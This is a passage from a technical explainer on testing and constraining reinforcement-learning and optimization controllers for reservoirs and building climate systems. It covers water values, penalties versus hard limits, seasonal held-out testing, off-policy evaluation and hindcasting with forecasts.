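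Assigning a value to the leftover water fixes this. If evaporation and leakage take 10% of it by January, a unit left in September is worth 70 × 0.9 = 63. Keeping all 60 units then scores 3,780, which makes it the best policy. In this example, any value above 40 per unit would give the same result.

RL has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Training usually runs in episodes, and the last situation in each episode has to be given a value. *Gymnasium (2024)*, a paper on a standard interface for RL training environments, distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where time ran out. The learning target is the last reward r after termination and r + γv after truncation, where γ is the discount factor and v is the estimated value of the situation in which the episode stopped. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning (2017)* describes confusing the two as a common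 mistake. If training episodes stop every 30 September, treating that cutoff as termination would give a full reservoir no value on that date.

Planners have several ways to value the water left in reservoirs at the end of a plan. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints (2019)* requires every reservoir to finish at its starting level, because the model would otherwise drain them all to save fuel costs. This is reasonable over a full year, but in a plan that runs from April to September, it would require reservoirs to be at their spring level at the end of a dry summer.

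*Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling (2019)* values leftover water at its energy content times the average price over the plan. In the September example, that average is 40, so releasing the water and keeping it would score the same. The method better suits the study's own reservoirs because they empty in about 7 and 12 days at full release.

Large hydropower systems more often use water values, which Aam and Gjelsvik (2018) trace back to the French engineer Pierre Massé, who worked without a computer. A water value is the expected gain from having one more unit in store. Planners calculate it backwards in time:

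Vₜ(S) = the maximum over x of { pₜx + E[Vₜ₊₁(S − x + i)] }

where S is the water stored at time t, x is the release, pₜ is the price, i is the uncertain inflow and E is the expected value. The water value is how much Vₜ rises when S rises by one unit. It depends on both the date and how full the reservoir already is.

*Water values* (2025), an explainer from Norway's energy regulator, NVE, describes how producers who set the water value too low sell too much and may empty their reservoirs before winter ends. If they set it too high, they have too much water in spring and must spill some without generating power.

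A water value can also be right when it is calculated and wrong a few weeks later. SINTEF (2025), a Norwegian research institute, describes how prices rose so steadily in 2021 that water values could be out of date before producers used them, which led to too much generation. Optimistic inflow forecasts cause a similar error. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts (2026)* shows that, in an idealized Brazilian system, they lead to larger releases now and a greater risk of running out of water before the next wet season.

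The results of standard planning software still need checking. Nycander and Böhlmark (2025), in *Evaluation of Methods for Long-term Hydropower Planning in Electricity Market Models*, tested two established models, EMPS and BID3, on a fictitious system resembling Sweden's. They calculated water values from 35 simulated years of inflow and ran the system through 100 others. With its default settings, EMPS set the values too low, kept reservoirs too low in winter and had to cut off some customers. BID3 avoided cuts but saved more water than was worthwhile. Adjusting the settings lowered the total cost for both models.

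### When stored water becomes a hazard

In this example, the same reservoir, which can hold 100 units, is on a river with a flood season from October to December. There is a 20% chance of a storm that brings 70 units of water. The dam can safely release 10 of these downstream, and the other 60 need empty space in the reservoir. If the storm comes, each unit stored above 40 on 30 September will therefore cause one unit of floodwater to flow over the top of the dam. We assume each unit of overflow does 500 in damage.

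The first 40 units are still worth 63 each. Each of the last 20 is worth 63 if no storm comes. If a storm does come, each of those units is worth nothing and causes 500 in damage, so its expected value is 0.8 × 63 − 0.2 × 500, or about −50. The table leaves out the value of the storm water that the reservoir catches.

| Plan for September | Score with leftover water at zero | Score with leftover water at 63 | Expected result with a flood season |
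|---|---|---|---|
| Release all 60 units | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Release 20, keep 40 | 800 | 3,320 | 3,320 |
| Keep all 60 units | 0 | 3,780 | 1,528 |

No single price works on both dates. The price of 63 fixed the first mistake, but it is too low for 31 December, because the flood season is over by then and all 60 units would be worth close to 70 each.

Real dams follow a similar calendar. Folsom Lake in California holds 967,000 acre-feet, and up to 600,000 of that is flood space (Forbis, 2019, *Forecast-Based Operations at Folsom Dam and Lake*). Operators lower the lake in the fall and let it rise again as the rainy season wanes, according to the local water district (SJWD, *Folsom Reservoir Water Releases FAQ*).

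A limit that changes only with the time of year may still be too crude, because the right limit can also depend on the expected regime. After the 2011 Brisbane floods, an official inquiry recommended lowering Wivenhoe Dam to 75% if the weather bureau issued a seasonal forecast similar to the one before that wet season, New Matilda reported.

A reward can also discourage the releases that make room for a flood. *Gym4ReaL (2025)*, a set of RL test problems, includes a dam whose reward has terms for daily demand, overflow and running short, plus a penalty for releasing more than the day's demand. That penalty is sensible in a drought, but lowering a reservoir before a flood season may require releasing more than demand. The policy then depends on whether the overflow term outweighs the penalty, which is one reason to study policies for several objectives at once.

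Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower*, built seasonal storage limits into the training. They simulated three Oregon reservoirs that belong to the utility Portland General Electric. Revenue alone did not capture the need to refill before the dry season, so they added a band of acceptable storage for each day, based on the operators' experience. The band is low from November to January, rises until May and stays high through the dry season. If storage leaves the band, the training episode ends and the remaining days earn nothing, as intended, because leaving the band is a real failure.

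### Penalties or hard limits

The storage band, like other constraints, can be written as a hard limit or a penalty. A hard limit rules out some actions or outcomes, while a penalty allows them but subtracts from the score. Penalties are popular partly because they are easy to add, but someone has to choose their weight. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies of heating and cooling that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

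The shadow price of a limit is how much the objective worsens for each unit of violation avoided. In the earlier office example, it was 2.5 kWh per kelvin-hour during the heat wave. A penalty proportional to the violation gives the same result as a hard limit once its weight exceeds the shadow price. With a smaller weight, the controller breaks the limit to save energy.

But the shadow price changes with the weather and the condition of the chillers. On the mild day it was zero, because the lowest cooling setting already kept the rooms comfortable. In the heat wave, it would rise to 4 if the chillers became so dirty that each kilowatt-hour of electricity removed 2.5 kWh of heat instead of 4. With a weight of 3, the controller would then keep the rooms cool with clean chillers but let the rooms get too warm with dirty ones.

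Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, found this effect across simulated buildings. They compared two MPC controllers with the same model and solver, one using a hard comfort limit and the other a penalty. The best penalty weight on the 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the hard limit. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, but no differently in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight ten times larger matched the hard limit everywhere, so the penalty no longer had any advantage.

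A penalty can sometimes work better than a hard limit. When the team cut the weight on comfort in the scoring formula to a hundredth of its original value, a suitable penalty beat the hard limit by 28%, because meeting the limit cost more than the comfort was worth. A hard limit also needs a backup rule for when no action can meet it. The team's rule was to minimize the violation first and only then consider cost.

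A controller can also break a limit described as "hard". In Liebeskind and colleagues' heated house, every controller with a hard comfort limit broke it at times. Some test periods started outside the comfort band, and the house had no cooling. Compared with the largest penalty in the main tests, the hard version of MPC used about 7% more energy and reduced discomfort by a third. The hard RL versions used about 30% more energy and reduced discomfort by 11% and 43%. Near the strict end of the range, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort took roughly a hundred times as much energy as with small penalties.

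Two common ways to impose limits on an RL policy are Lagrangian methods and projection layers. A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight during training for as long as violations stay above a threshold. It controls the average violation, so individual steps can still break the limit, and a weight that settles during mild weather may be too low for a heat wave. A projection layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts will meet the limit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that projection can still leave small violations, so it also needs a fallback.

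In the simulated buildings, projection kept rooms comfortable from the start of training, but its energy and carbon costs later rose for reasons the team could not identify. The Lagrangian policy eventually achieved the best overall score. The policy trained with a fixed penalty never learned to keep the rooms comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was well above the shadow price. The team suspects that one shared reward for the whole building made it hard to learn which room had caused the loss. This ranking is weak evidence for choosing an algorithm because it rests on only two long runs per method, but the fixed-penalty result shows that a correct weight may not be enough to keep rooms comfortable.

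The Oregon simulation compared the two approaches for water. In one version, the learned planner set a storage target that each day's schedule had to meet. In the other, it set a water value that the schedule could trade against revenue. Over one test year, the version with targets earned 0.8% more than the utility's usual method, and the version with water values earned 4.2% less. Only the version with targets kept storage above the bottom of the storage band all year.

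The utility usually tries to end each day with as much water as it started with. In the simulation, wind and solar forecasts were often too high, so the reservoirs made up the difference, and each day's lower level became the next day's target. Storage dropped below the band twice and had not recovered from the second drop by the end of the year. With less wind and solar power on the system, the learned targets earned 1 to 2% less than the usual method but still protected the storage.

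For the chiller plants, Luo and colleagues avoided penalties because the managers found it very hard to say what a violation was worth. A penalty describes what operators want if they can put a value on a violation and would accept one at that value. Otherwise, a hard limit with a clear backup rule is easier to write and to check.

### From a complaint to a measurable term

Operators often notice that a limit is missing only after the controller has exploited the gap. Suppose a shopping centre's learned controller saves energy by raising the temperature of the chilled water. This works well in spring, but in July shopkeepers complain that the air feels clammy. The figures below are invented, and the same steps would apply to a reservoir or a power grid.

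1. Record when and where each complaint happened, and find similar hours without complaints. Here, all nine complaints came on humid afternoons.

2. Look for a reading that separates the two groups. Room temperature was normal in both, but relative humidity was above 65% in the hours with complaints and below 60% in the others. If no reading separates them, install a sensor or leave the decision with a person. A limit on the wrong reading gives false reassurance.

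3. Find the action behind it. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so the likely cause is the chilled-water setpoint.

4. Choose the form. Capping the setpoint at 7°C is easy to enforce but only indirectly addresses the complaint. Limiting indoor humidity to 60% addresses it directly but requires a prediction. A penalty makes sense only if the manager can say how much energy one clammy hour is worth, and its weight must exceed the shadow price on the most humid days.

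5. State when the term applies. A year-round cap would waste energy in dry weather, so it might apply only when the outdoor dew point is above 16°C. Name the operating mode and the sensor as well.

6. Replay at least a year of records. Count how many of the complaints the new term catches, how often the old controller would have broken it, and how often it leaves no permitted action. If the records lack a humid summer, test invented humid days too.

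7. Ask how the controller could satisfy the term in a way nobody wants. A closed valve could have earned reward in Ali and colleagues' hotel system, and here the controller might keep out humid air by cutting ventilation. If so, add a minimum for fresh air.

8. Decide which limit gives way first if they conflict, and what takes over if no action is left. Then ask the shopkeepers again on the next humid afternoon, because low humidity readings don't prove that the air has stopped feeling clammy.

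## Testing across seasons before connection

Replaying a year of records can show whether a new limit would have caught the humid afternoons, but it is less useful for testing a whole controller, because the records show what happened under the old controller and a learned one would have pushed the plant into different states. Operators therefore test on a mix of held-out records and simulations. Both can be falsely reassuring, usually because the test conditions are closer to the training conditions than next winter's will be.

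### Why random splits flatter a model

A common way to test a model is to train it on a random 80% of the data and measure its error on the other 20%. This works when the records are independent, but a room at 23.1°C at 14:00 will be very close to 23.1°C at 14:05. With five-minute records, the chance that both neighbours of a test record are also held out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test records have a near-copy in the training data, so a model can score well by reproducing the nearest reading without having learned how heat moves through the building. The shuffled grid snapshots used to test Grid Mind had the same weakness.

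The remedy is to hold out blocks of time that last longer than a spell of similar weather. Even a week may be too short. Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* that consecutive weeks in July can be so alike that testing on the second is a weak test of generalization.

Holding out the most recent full year tests whether the controller can handle another round of familiar seasons on slightly older equipment. Holding out every summer is a harsher test, because the training data then contains no examples of that regime. In both cases it helps to discard a few days at each boundary between training and test periods, because walls and floors retain heat from one period into the next.

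Many buildings don't have enough records to hold out a season for testing. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) includes data from 11 North American buildings. The three in California have four years each, the three in Syracuse, New York, have two, and the five in Needham, Massachusetts, have one. The buildings with the shortest records are in places with cold winters, and holding out Needham's only winter leaves none to train on.

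Held-out data also no longer provide an independent test once someone uses them to choose a setting. For the ADAPT model, Yang and colleagues tried several weights for the heat-balance equation, compared the errors after the move from winter to summer, and used the best weight for the rest of the paper. That weight gave the 7% room-temperature error reported earlier, while the heaviest gave 9.3%, little better than leaving the equation out. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing the weight on the test season. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, were more careful: they trained in one city's climate, tuned on two others and kept three more for testing.

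### A coverage table

Splitting by date doesn't guarantee that the test contains the conditions that matter. A coverage table checks this by counting the records for each combination of temperature and demand ranges. The invented figures below represent three years of hourly records from a cooling plant.

| Outdoor temperature | Load below 40% | Load 40–80% | Load above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10°C | 6,900 h | 1,100 h | 0 h |
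| 10–20°C | 7,400 h | 3,300 h | 80 h |
| 20–30°C | 2,100 h | 4,500 h | 640 h |
| Above 30°C | 20 h | 200 h | 40 h |

Only 1% of the hours are above 30°C, so a controller could fail in all of them and still pass in 99% of hours. Test reports should therefore give the result for the worst regime alongside the average.

Counting hours can also overstate the evidence. If all 40 hours in the bottom right cell come from one four-day heat wave, they amount to one example, and the operator can train on it or test on it but not both. Recording the number of separate spells in each cell, as well as the hours, would make this visible.

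The operator also needs to decide how to handle the empty cell, cold weather with a heavy cooling load. The building has never had that combination, but it would if a tenant installed servers. The operator can test the learned controller on it in simulation, or use the rule-based controller whenever it occurs.

### Synthetic extremes and the worst regime

To fill the cells with little data, engineers can take a real heat wave, add 3°C and raise the load to the building's record high. Humidity has to change plausibly with temperature, or the test covers weather that can't occur. The same tests should include equipment faults, such as a fouled chiller or a thermometer stuck at one reading. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues also varied the building, running policies in 18 generated buildings under six weather scenarios.

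Adding random noise to ordinary weather is an easier but weaker test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine in each simulated heating season with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which generates noise that drifts but is always pulled back towards its average. This preserves the yearly pattern, as the team intended, but it also means the noise is unlikely to produce a long cold spell unlike anything in the original weather file.

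The same study simulated a heating season for a house in Madrid. Most zones stayed in or close to their comfort range, but one bedroom fell up to 2°C below it in the coldest months. Averaging over seven zones and a whole season can hide a shortfall like this.

A learned controller doesn't always perform worst in the regime held out of its training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, trained controllers for a simulated building on weather from four places in Greece and tested them on a fifth, Lamia. With their better controller, temperatures were outside a narrow target band (23 to 24°C) 28% of the time in Lamia but 34% in Trikala, one of the training locations. Trikala seems to be hard for any controller, since temperatures there were outside the band 38% of the time with the rule-based one.

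Reporting only the reward can mislead. Their weaker controller, which had no memory of past readings, earned a higher reward than the rule-based controller in all five places, but it also spent more time outside the band and used more power in each. In Lamia, its average reward was 0.21 against 0.07, but it was outside the band 46% of the time against 35% and used about 9% more power. This may have happened because the reward included a bonus that rose smoothly near the target temperature.

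### How much four simulated controllers lost

A learned controller may perform worse in a new season because it is poorly suited to that season or because the season is harder for any controller. Testers need a second controller, trained in the new season, to tell which. The operator also needs results in the same weather from the controller being replaced to decide whether to connect the learned one at all. None of these four studies reports both comparisons in numbers.

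| Simulated plant | Training conditions | Test conditions | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's benchmark building | 14 days in July | 14 days from the 6th of each month, August to November | The building's usual schedule | Better in all four months, although every score fell |
| ADAPT: office and data centre | Summer or winter; Stockholm or Arizona | The other season or climate | The same type of controller with other prediction models | Best overall; loss described as marginal, without figures |
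| SustainGym building | Tucson, days 1–200 | Tucson and New York, days 400–600 | Ordinary training against robust training | In New York, robust training cut the penalty by 8–33% |
| House with a heat pump | Sound insulation and windows | Degraded insulation, windows and air-tightness | The same controller in the undamaged house | Comfort violations mostly near 0.1°C, at most about 0.5°C; more energy every time |

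The Google experiment used the benchmark's model of an office in Mountain View, California. Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues trained two RL agents on a two-week period in July. The agents scored −119.2 and −115.2 on that same period, against −167.5 for the building's usual schedule, and beat the schedule in every later month. Both the agents' and the schedule's scores fell steadily from August to November, which the team attributes to the growing need for heat.

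This is encouraging, but the schedule was a weak baseline. The team averaged one agent's actions over each week to get constant weekly setpoints, and even these performed better than the schedule. The study therefore supports replacing that schedule, though a better schedule might be enough. It doesn't show how much performance the agents lost by training only in July, because the team didn't train an agent in November for comparison. The tests also stop before the coldest months.

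ADAPT's control results are harder to interpret. The prediction errors reported above show that its model predicted more accurately in a new season than its rivals. For the control tests, Yang and colleagues froze that model and trained an RL controller online using its forecasts. This tests whether the prediction model transfers, which is easier to achieve than moving a finished policy unchanged from summer to winter. The headline reductions of 7.3% in energy and 30.2% in discomfort, relative to the strongest rival, come from tests without a change of season.

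The Stockholm and Arizona tests used a simulated data centre with two server zones and a permitted range of 20 to 26°C. In both directions, ADAPT's model led to larger energy savings and smaller temperature violations than the other models. But the building has no windows and its servers produce most of the heat, so a change in climate probably matters less there than in an office.

Transfer can also be easier in one direction than the other. In the seasonal office tests, ADAPT's model predicted occupancy exactly 98% of the time when transferred from summer to winter, but only 77% of the time from winter to summer. Summer occupancy may simply have been less regular, but testing only one direction would not have revealed the difference.

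SustainGym, a set of simulated control problems, provides the clearest numbers. In its building task, each zone has its own agent, which sets the heat supplied to that zone. Penalties for control effort and for missing the target temperature add up over a day, and Qu and colleagues convert the total into a score:

score = 1 − penalty/9,000

The study tested three established methods of training agents as a team. With ordinary training, they scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.82 on the later Tucson days, and 0.44, 0.48 and 0.65 in New York. The underlying penalty was about two to five times larger in New York. The method with the lowest score in Tucson had the highest in New York, so an operator who chose by the Tucson scores would have missed the best method for New York. Some of the drop must come from New York's harder weather, but the study can't show how much because it included no agent trained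 in New York and no rule-based controller.

The Tucson test may also be a weaker test of seasonal change than it appears. If day 1 is 1 January, training ran until mid-July and the test ran from early February to late August of the following year, so training had already covered most of the calendar months in the test.

The robust training in the table prepares for change by assuming bad luck. It values an action at

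r + γ × the lowest expected value of what follows, over all models within distance ρ of the training one

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and ρ sets the amount of caution. If the real building lies within that distance, its true value is provably at least as high as the robust estimate. In New York, the better robust version raised the scores to 0.63, 0.52 and 0.73. With only five training runs per method, just the first of these gains is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

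The heat-pump study varied the building rather than the weather. Manjavacas and colleagues trained an agent to set the water temperature and floor-heating valves in a simulated house in Stockholm, then ran it unchanged in versions of the house that lost more heat. Some had walls that conducted 10 to 20% more heat, some let in up to three times as much air, and one had windows that lost about four times as much heat. The agent kept comfort violations small, which is a good result, but it used more energy. Any controller would use more energy in a house that loses more heat, so the increase may have been unavoidable or a sign of poor control. Testing a conventional controller in the same houses would have helped show which.

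### Scoring a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would score by using logs from an old one. It needs neither a simulator nor a live trial, so it is an attractive option for a plant that nobody wants to experiment on. In its simplest form, it reweights what happened:

estimated score = the average over all logged steps of [πₙ(a|s) / πₒ(a|s)] × r

where πₙ(a|s) and πₒ(a|s) are the probabilities that the new and old policies choose the logged action a in situation s, and r is the reward that followed. Actions that the new policy favours count for more, and actions it would never take count for nothing.

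Suppose the old controller set the chilled water at random to 7°C with probability 0.9 or 9°C with probability 0.1. The new policy always chooses 9°C. About 100 of the 1,000 logged hours used 9°C water. Each of these gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and the rest get zero, so the estimate is effectively the average of those 100 hours. If the old controller had chosen 9°C only 1% of the time, the estimate would rest on about ten hours, and one unusual afternoon could change it noticeably.

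If the old controller never chose 9°C, every weight is zero, and so is the estimate. When the reward is minus the energy used, an estimate of zero means the plant used no energy, so the formula gives the best possible score to a policy the logs contain no information about.

Most rule-based controllers have this problem because they always respond to the same conditions in the same way. Heat storage makes it worse because the temperature at three o'clock depends on what the controller did all morning, so the method has to multiply the ratios along a whole sequence of actions. If the old controller had a 90% chance of matching the new one each hour, it would match for a full day about 8% of the time and for a full week about twice in 100 million tries.

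Other methods avoid these weights by fitting a model to the logs and using it to evaluate the new actions. They still have to guess about actions that the logs don't contain. Wang and colleagues explain that the estimated value of one action depends on the estimated value of the next, so an error about an untried action feeds back into the estimates for earlier ones. Training then pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, including those whose values are overestimated.

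They tested this in two simulated buildings with two sets of logs, one from a controller that explored widely while it learned and one from an expert controller that varied its actions in only 10% of steps. Standard RL algorithms learned well from the varied logs but did much worse with the expert logs, even though those showed better control. Algorithms that penalize departures from the logged actions handled both. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for evaluation: most methods became less accurate as more of the data came from a policy very different from the one under test.

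Coverage has to hold season by season. A controller may have tried 9°C water on dozens of spring days but never in August, and the spring data can't show whether water at that temperature would leave the air clammy in August. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) sets separate formal conditions for actions and states. The logged actions must not have negligible probabilities, and the recorded histories must span the plant's physical states. In practice, an engineer can count how many different setpoints the old controller used in each cell of the coverage table.

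If the old controller always took the same action in the same conditions, the operator can vary its setpoints slightly, within safe limits, for a year before the evaluation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which actions to try. Concentrating on actions that already work well makes the estimate less noisy but risks missing actions that the new policy would take. The variation also uses some extra energy or reduces comfort. If that is unacceptable, unit tests of single actions can still catch gross errors, but they don't estimate the total score.

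### How many winters are enough

Some failures would be serious even if they happened only once in twenty winters, such as frozen pipes in a hospital. Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing in each winter, and winters are independent. The chance of n winters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

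| Winters without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% a winter |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten winters without a failure can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a controller that fails one winter in four. A controller that fails one winter in ten would get through ten winters without a failure 35% of the time. If one of the ten winters has a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to 39%. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 winters with no failures, or 93 with one.

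None of the deployments described so far has a published record of even ten winters. For failures caused by extreme cold, running the controller in ten buildings in one city is closer to one trial than to ten, because the buildings share the same cold spells. Over 59 years, the equipment, tenants and climate would also change, so results from the first winters would be little help in predicting the controller's performance in the last ones.

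Simulation can help with the weather part of this problem. Weather stations often have decades of records, so engineers can run the controller through 59 real winters in a few days. Reservoir operators can do something similar with river flow records. If the simulated building responds as the real one would, those runs are fair evidence about failures that weather causes. A set of 1,000 noisy copies of ten recorded winters is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't contain 1,000 independent cold spells.

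All the runs also share the simulator's mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out a fault that would make the controller fail in half of all real winters. That adds 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, to the probability of failure next winter. A thousand simulated winters without a failure would lower the formula's limit to 0.3%, but they wouldn't reduce this added risk.

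Google's benchmark shows how such a mistake can arise. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues calibrated their simulator on two July days in the Mountain View office and tested it on a third. Its temperatures that day were off by 0.56°C on average, compared with 1.62°C before calibration. But the fitted value for heat exchange with the outside air was higher than the weather justified, probably because it compensated for sunshine and other radiation that the simulator left out. The two errors may roughly cancel in July but may not in January, when the sun is weaker and the temperature difference across the walls is larger. Contributors have since added a model of radiation inside the building.

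Manjavacas and colleagues found other gaps when they connected their controller to the real house in Madrid. The house's wireless valve relays sometimes lost their connection, which could delay a command by half an hour. Two readings used in training weren't available, and the simulator had not included steam from showers spreading through open bathroom doors. Simulating more winters would not have revealed these problems. The team revised the simulator and retrained the agents. The live run, from 24 March to 5 April 2026, came too late in the season to test severe cold.

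A real winter counts as only one trial in the table, but it provides thousands of readings for checking the simulator. The most useful readings come from the coldest week. If the simulated rooms stay warm that week while the real ones cool down, the clean simulated winters are poor evidence about cold spells, however many there are.

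## Testing a reservoir policy on the river-flow record

A reservoir policy is in one way easier to test on past records than a building controller. A room's recorded temperature depends on what the old controller did, but rain and snowmelt bring roughly the same water to a dam whatever its operator does. Engineers can therefore take decades of recorded inflow, replace the old releases with the new policy's, and calculate how full the lake would have been. However, the inflow record still depends on upstream decisions. Above Lake Como in Italy, hydropower plants release less water in summer and more in autumn and winter, when electricity prices are higher. If the plants changed this schedule, the lake's inflow would change too.

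### What a rule curve balances

Lake Mendocino in northern California has trade-offs typical of reservoirs. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns its dam, which protects towns along the Russian River from floods. The lake also supplies drinking water, drives a small hydropower plant and keeps the river flowing for salmon and steelhead. These uses conflict because floods usually come between November and April, when the lake also has to fill.

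A rule curve, or guide curve, settles this conflict with a table of how much water the operator may keep on each date. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives the lake's long-standing curve in acre-feet (one acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres).

| Date | Permitted storage |
|---|---|
| 1 November to 1 March | 68,400 acre-feet |
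| 1 March to 10 May | Rises to 111,000 acre-feet |
| 10 May to 1 October | 111,000 acre-feet |
| 1 October to 1 November | Falls back to 68,400 acre-feet |

The lake holds 116,500 acre-feet before water runs over the spillway. The local water agency, Sonoma Water, decides how much to release when storage is below the curve, and the Corps decides when it is above. The Corps's old manual required it to release the excess as quickly as feasible, whatever the forecast. If the rain then stopped in January, no later storms replaced the released water.

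Rule curves can also go out of date. Lake Mendocino receives some of its water through a tunnel from the Eel River, and these deliveries fell in 2006, but the lake's rule curve stayed the same. Forbis and Ly (2025) note in *Application of forecast-informed reservoir operations at US Army Corps of Engineers dams* that the Corps' manuals can be decades old and may not reflect changes in the watershed.

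### Replaying the record

A hindcast of a reservoir policy goes through the record one day (or hour) at a time:

1. Set the lake to its recorded level on the first day.
2. Give the policy only what an operator would have known that morning, including the forecast.
3. Let the policy propose a release, then reduce it if the outlets can't pass that much or the flow would change too suddenly.
4. Calculate the new storage as sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + qₜ₊₁ − rₜ₊₁, where s is storage, q is the recorded inflow after evaporation and other losses, and r is the release.
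5. Run the release through a model of the river, add the recorded flow from tributaries, and log every broken limit, such as a flooded town or too little water for fish.
6. Start the next day from the calculated storage, not the recorded one, so that a mistake in January carries over into July.

Running the old rule curve through the same steps provides the baseline.

The forecast in step 2 must not contain information from later days. In this invented example, a lake that can hold 100 units starts with 80. The policy releases 10 units a day if the forecast inflow would otherwise take the lake above 100, and 2 units a day if not. A storm arrives on day 4, and the forecasts issued at the time first showed it on the morning of day 3.

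| Day | Inflow | Using recorded inflow as the forecast: release, then storage | Using the forecast issued that morning: release, then storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10, then 72 | 2, then 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 10, then 64 | 2, then 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 10, then 56 | 10, then 72 |
| 4 | 50 | 10, then 96 | 10, then 100, with 12 over the spillway |
| 5 | 10 | 10, then 96 | 10, then 100 |

Both columns show the same policy, but it appears safe only when it has access to future data. Operators at Lake Mendocino faced a similar problem in February 2019, when forecasts did not predict that a storm would stall over the basin, and they had less warning than they expected.

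Perfect forecasts also distort what a policy learns, because it comes to rely on information that no operator can get. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) used an RL method to choose how far ahead the forecasts given to a Lake Como policy should extend. The method chose 20 to 25 days with perfect forecasts but only three days with real ones.

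Archives of old forecasts are often short, so forecasters rerun a recent model on past weather, using only data from before each forecast date. These reforecasts may be better for testing than the original forecasts, since an operator today would use the recent model. They can still leak information if someone tuned the model on the test years. At Lake Como, the company that made the short-range forecasts calibrated its river model on the same lake-level record that the study used, so those forecasts may look somewhat better than they would in a new year.

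Reforecasts also reveal bias. The Lake Mendocino reforecasts tended to underpredict inflow from December to March, but the bias was smaller for the largest inflows, which matter most for flood releases.

### Extending a short record

A 33-year record has only about a 28% chance of containing a 1-in-100-year flood. One way to test a policy on rarer floods is to enlarge real storms. For Lake Mendocino, forecasters took four storms, from 1986, 1995, 1997 and 2006, and scaled each to the size of both a 200-year and a 500-year flood, then scaled the forecasts to match. This tests the dam severely, but it may assume that forecasters would predict a 500-year storm about as well as they predicted the smaller original.

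A second way is to generate synthetic flows with a statistical model. In its simplest form,

qₜ₊₁ = m + ρ(qₜ − m) + e

where q is the monthly flow, m is its average, ρ is the fraction of this month's departure from average that persists into the next, and e is a random amount. Real models let these numbers vary by month and prevent negative flows. A thousand generated years will include longer droughts than the record does, but they inherit the record's average and its persistence. If the record is too wet, the synthetic droughts will be too mild.

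Engineers can also generate synthetic forecasts whose errors resemble those of real forecasts. Zanutto and colleagues had real short-range forecasts only from 2014 onwards, so they generated synthetic ones for 1999 to 2013, three-quarters of the period they studied.

### Learned policies in simulation

The learned reservoir policies in the table come from simulations. None of the studies reports that its policy operated a real dam or shows that its test years fell outside the climate of its training years.

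| Reservoirs | Data | Results in wet or dry years | Were the test years new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Como, Italy | Daily, 1999–2018 | Averages over all 20 years | No, the same years served for training and scoring |
| Folsom, California | Monthly results that include the 1987–1992 drought | Drought shown separately | Not established |
| Hydropower system in Ecuador | Hourly operation | Not established | Not established |
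| Two dams in Québec, Canada | Hourly, December 2010 to November 2022, without March to June | One of eight cases comes from September of a wet year | Later years on the same river |

The Lake Como policies had to limit days of flooding, water shortages downstream and days with a very low lake. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates found so far, tried two million policies in each run. It produced a set of policies that balance the three aims differently. The policies that used forecasts held the lake higher before the irrigation season because they could approach the flood level more safely.

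This set was 18% better in hypervolume than policies without forecasts, and 6% better than an earlier method that chose the forecasts before the policy. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies improves on, so the 18% doesn't mean 18% fewer floods or shortages.

Trying so many policies on one 20-year history risks fitting them to chance events in that record. The main forecast-based policies had 55 parameters each, and the team scored them on the same years used to set those parameters. The team could have run a fairer test by holding out 2019 to 2022, which included northern Italy's severe drought in 2022. The preferred policies needed only the short-range forecasts, and both these and the lake records ran to 2022.

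*Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Methods for Reservoir Operation Management and Control* (Sadeghi Tabas, 2021) compared four RL methods with a standard operating policy at Folsom. In its usual form, such a policy meets demand in full while there is water and stores the rest, up to the flood limit. Three of the four methods performed well, and a later version, *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024), also describes them as robust in meeting demand. But the standard policy is a weak baseline in a long drought, because it doesn't ration water until the reservoir is nearly empty. Beating it during the 1987 to 1992 drought would show that a policy had learned to save water, but if those years were also in the training data, it would be little evidence of how the policy would handle an unfamiliar drought.

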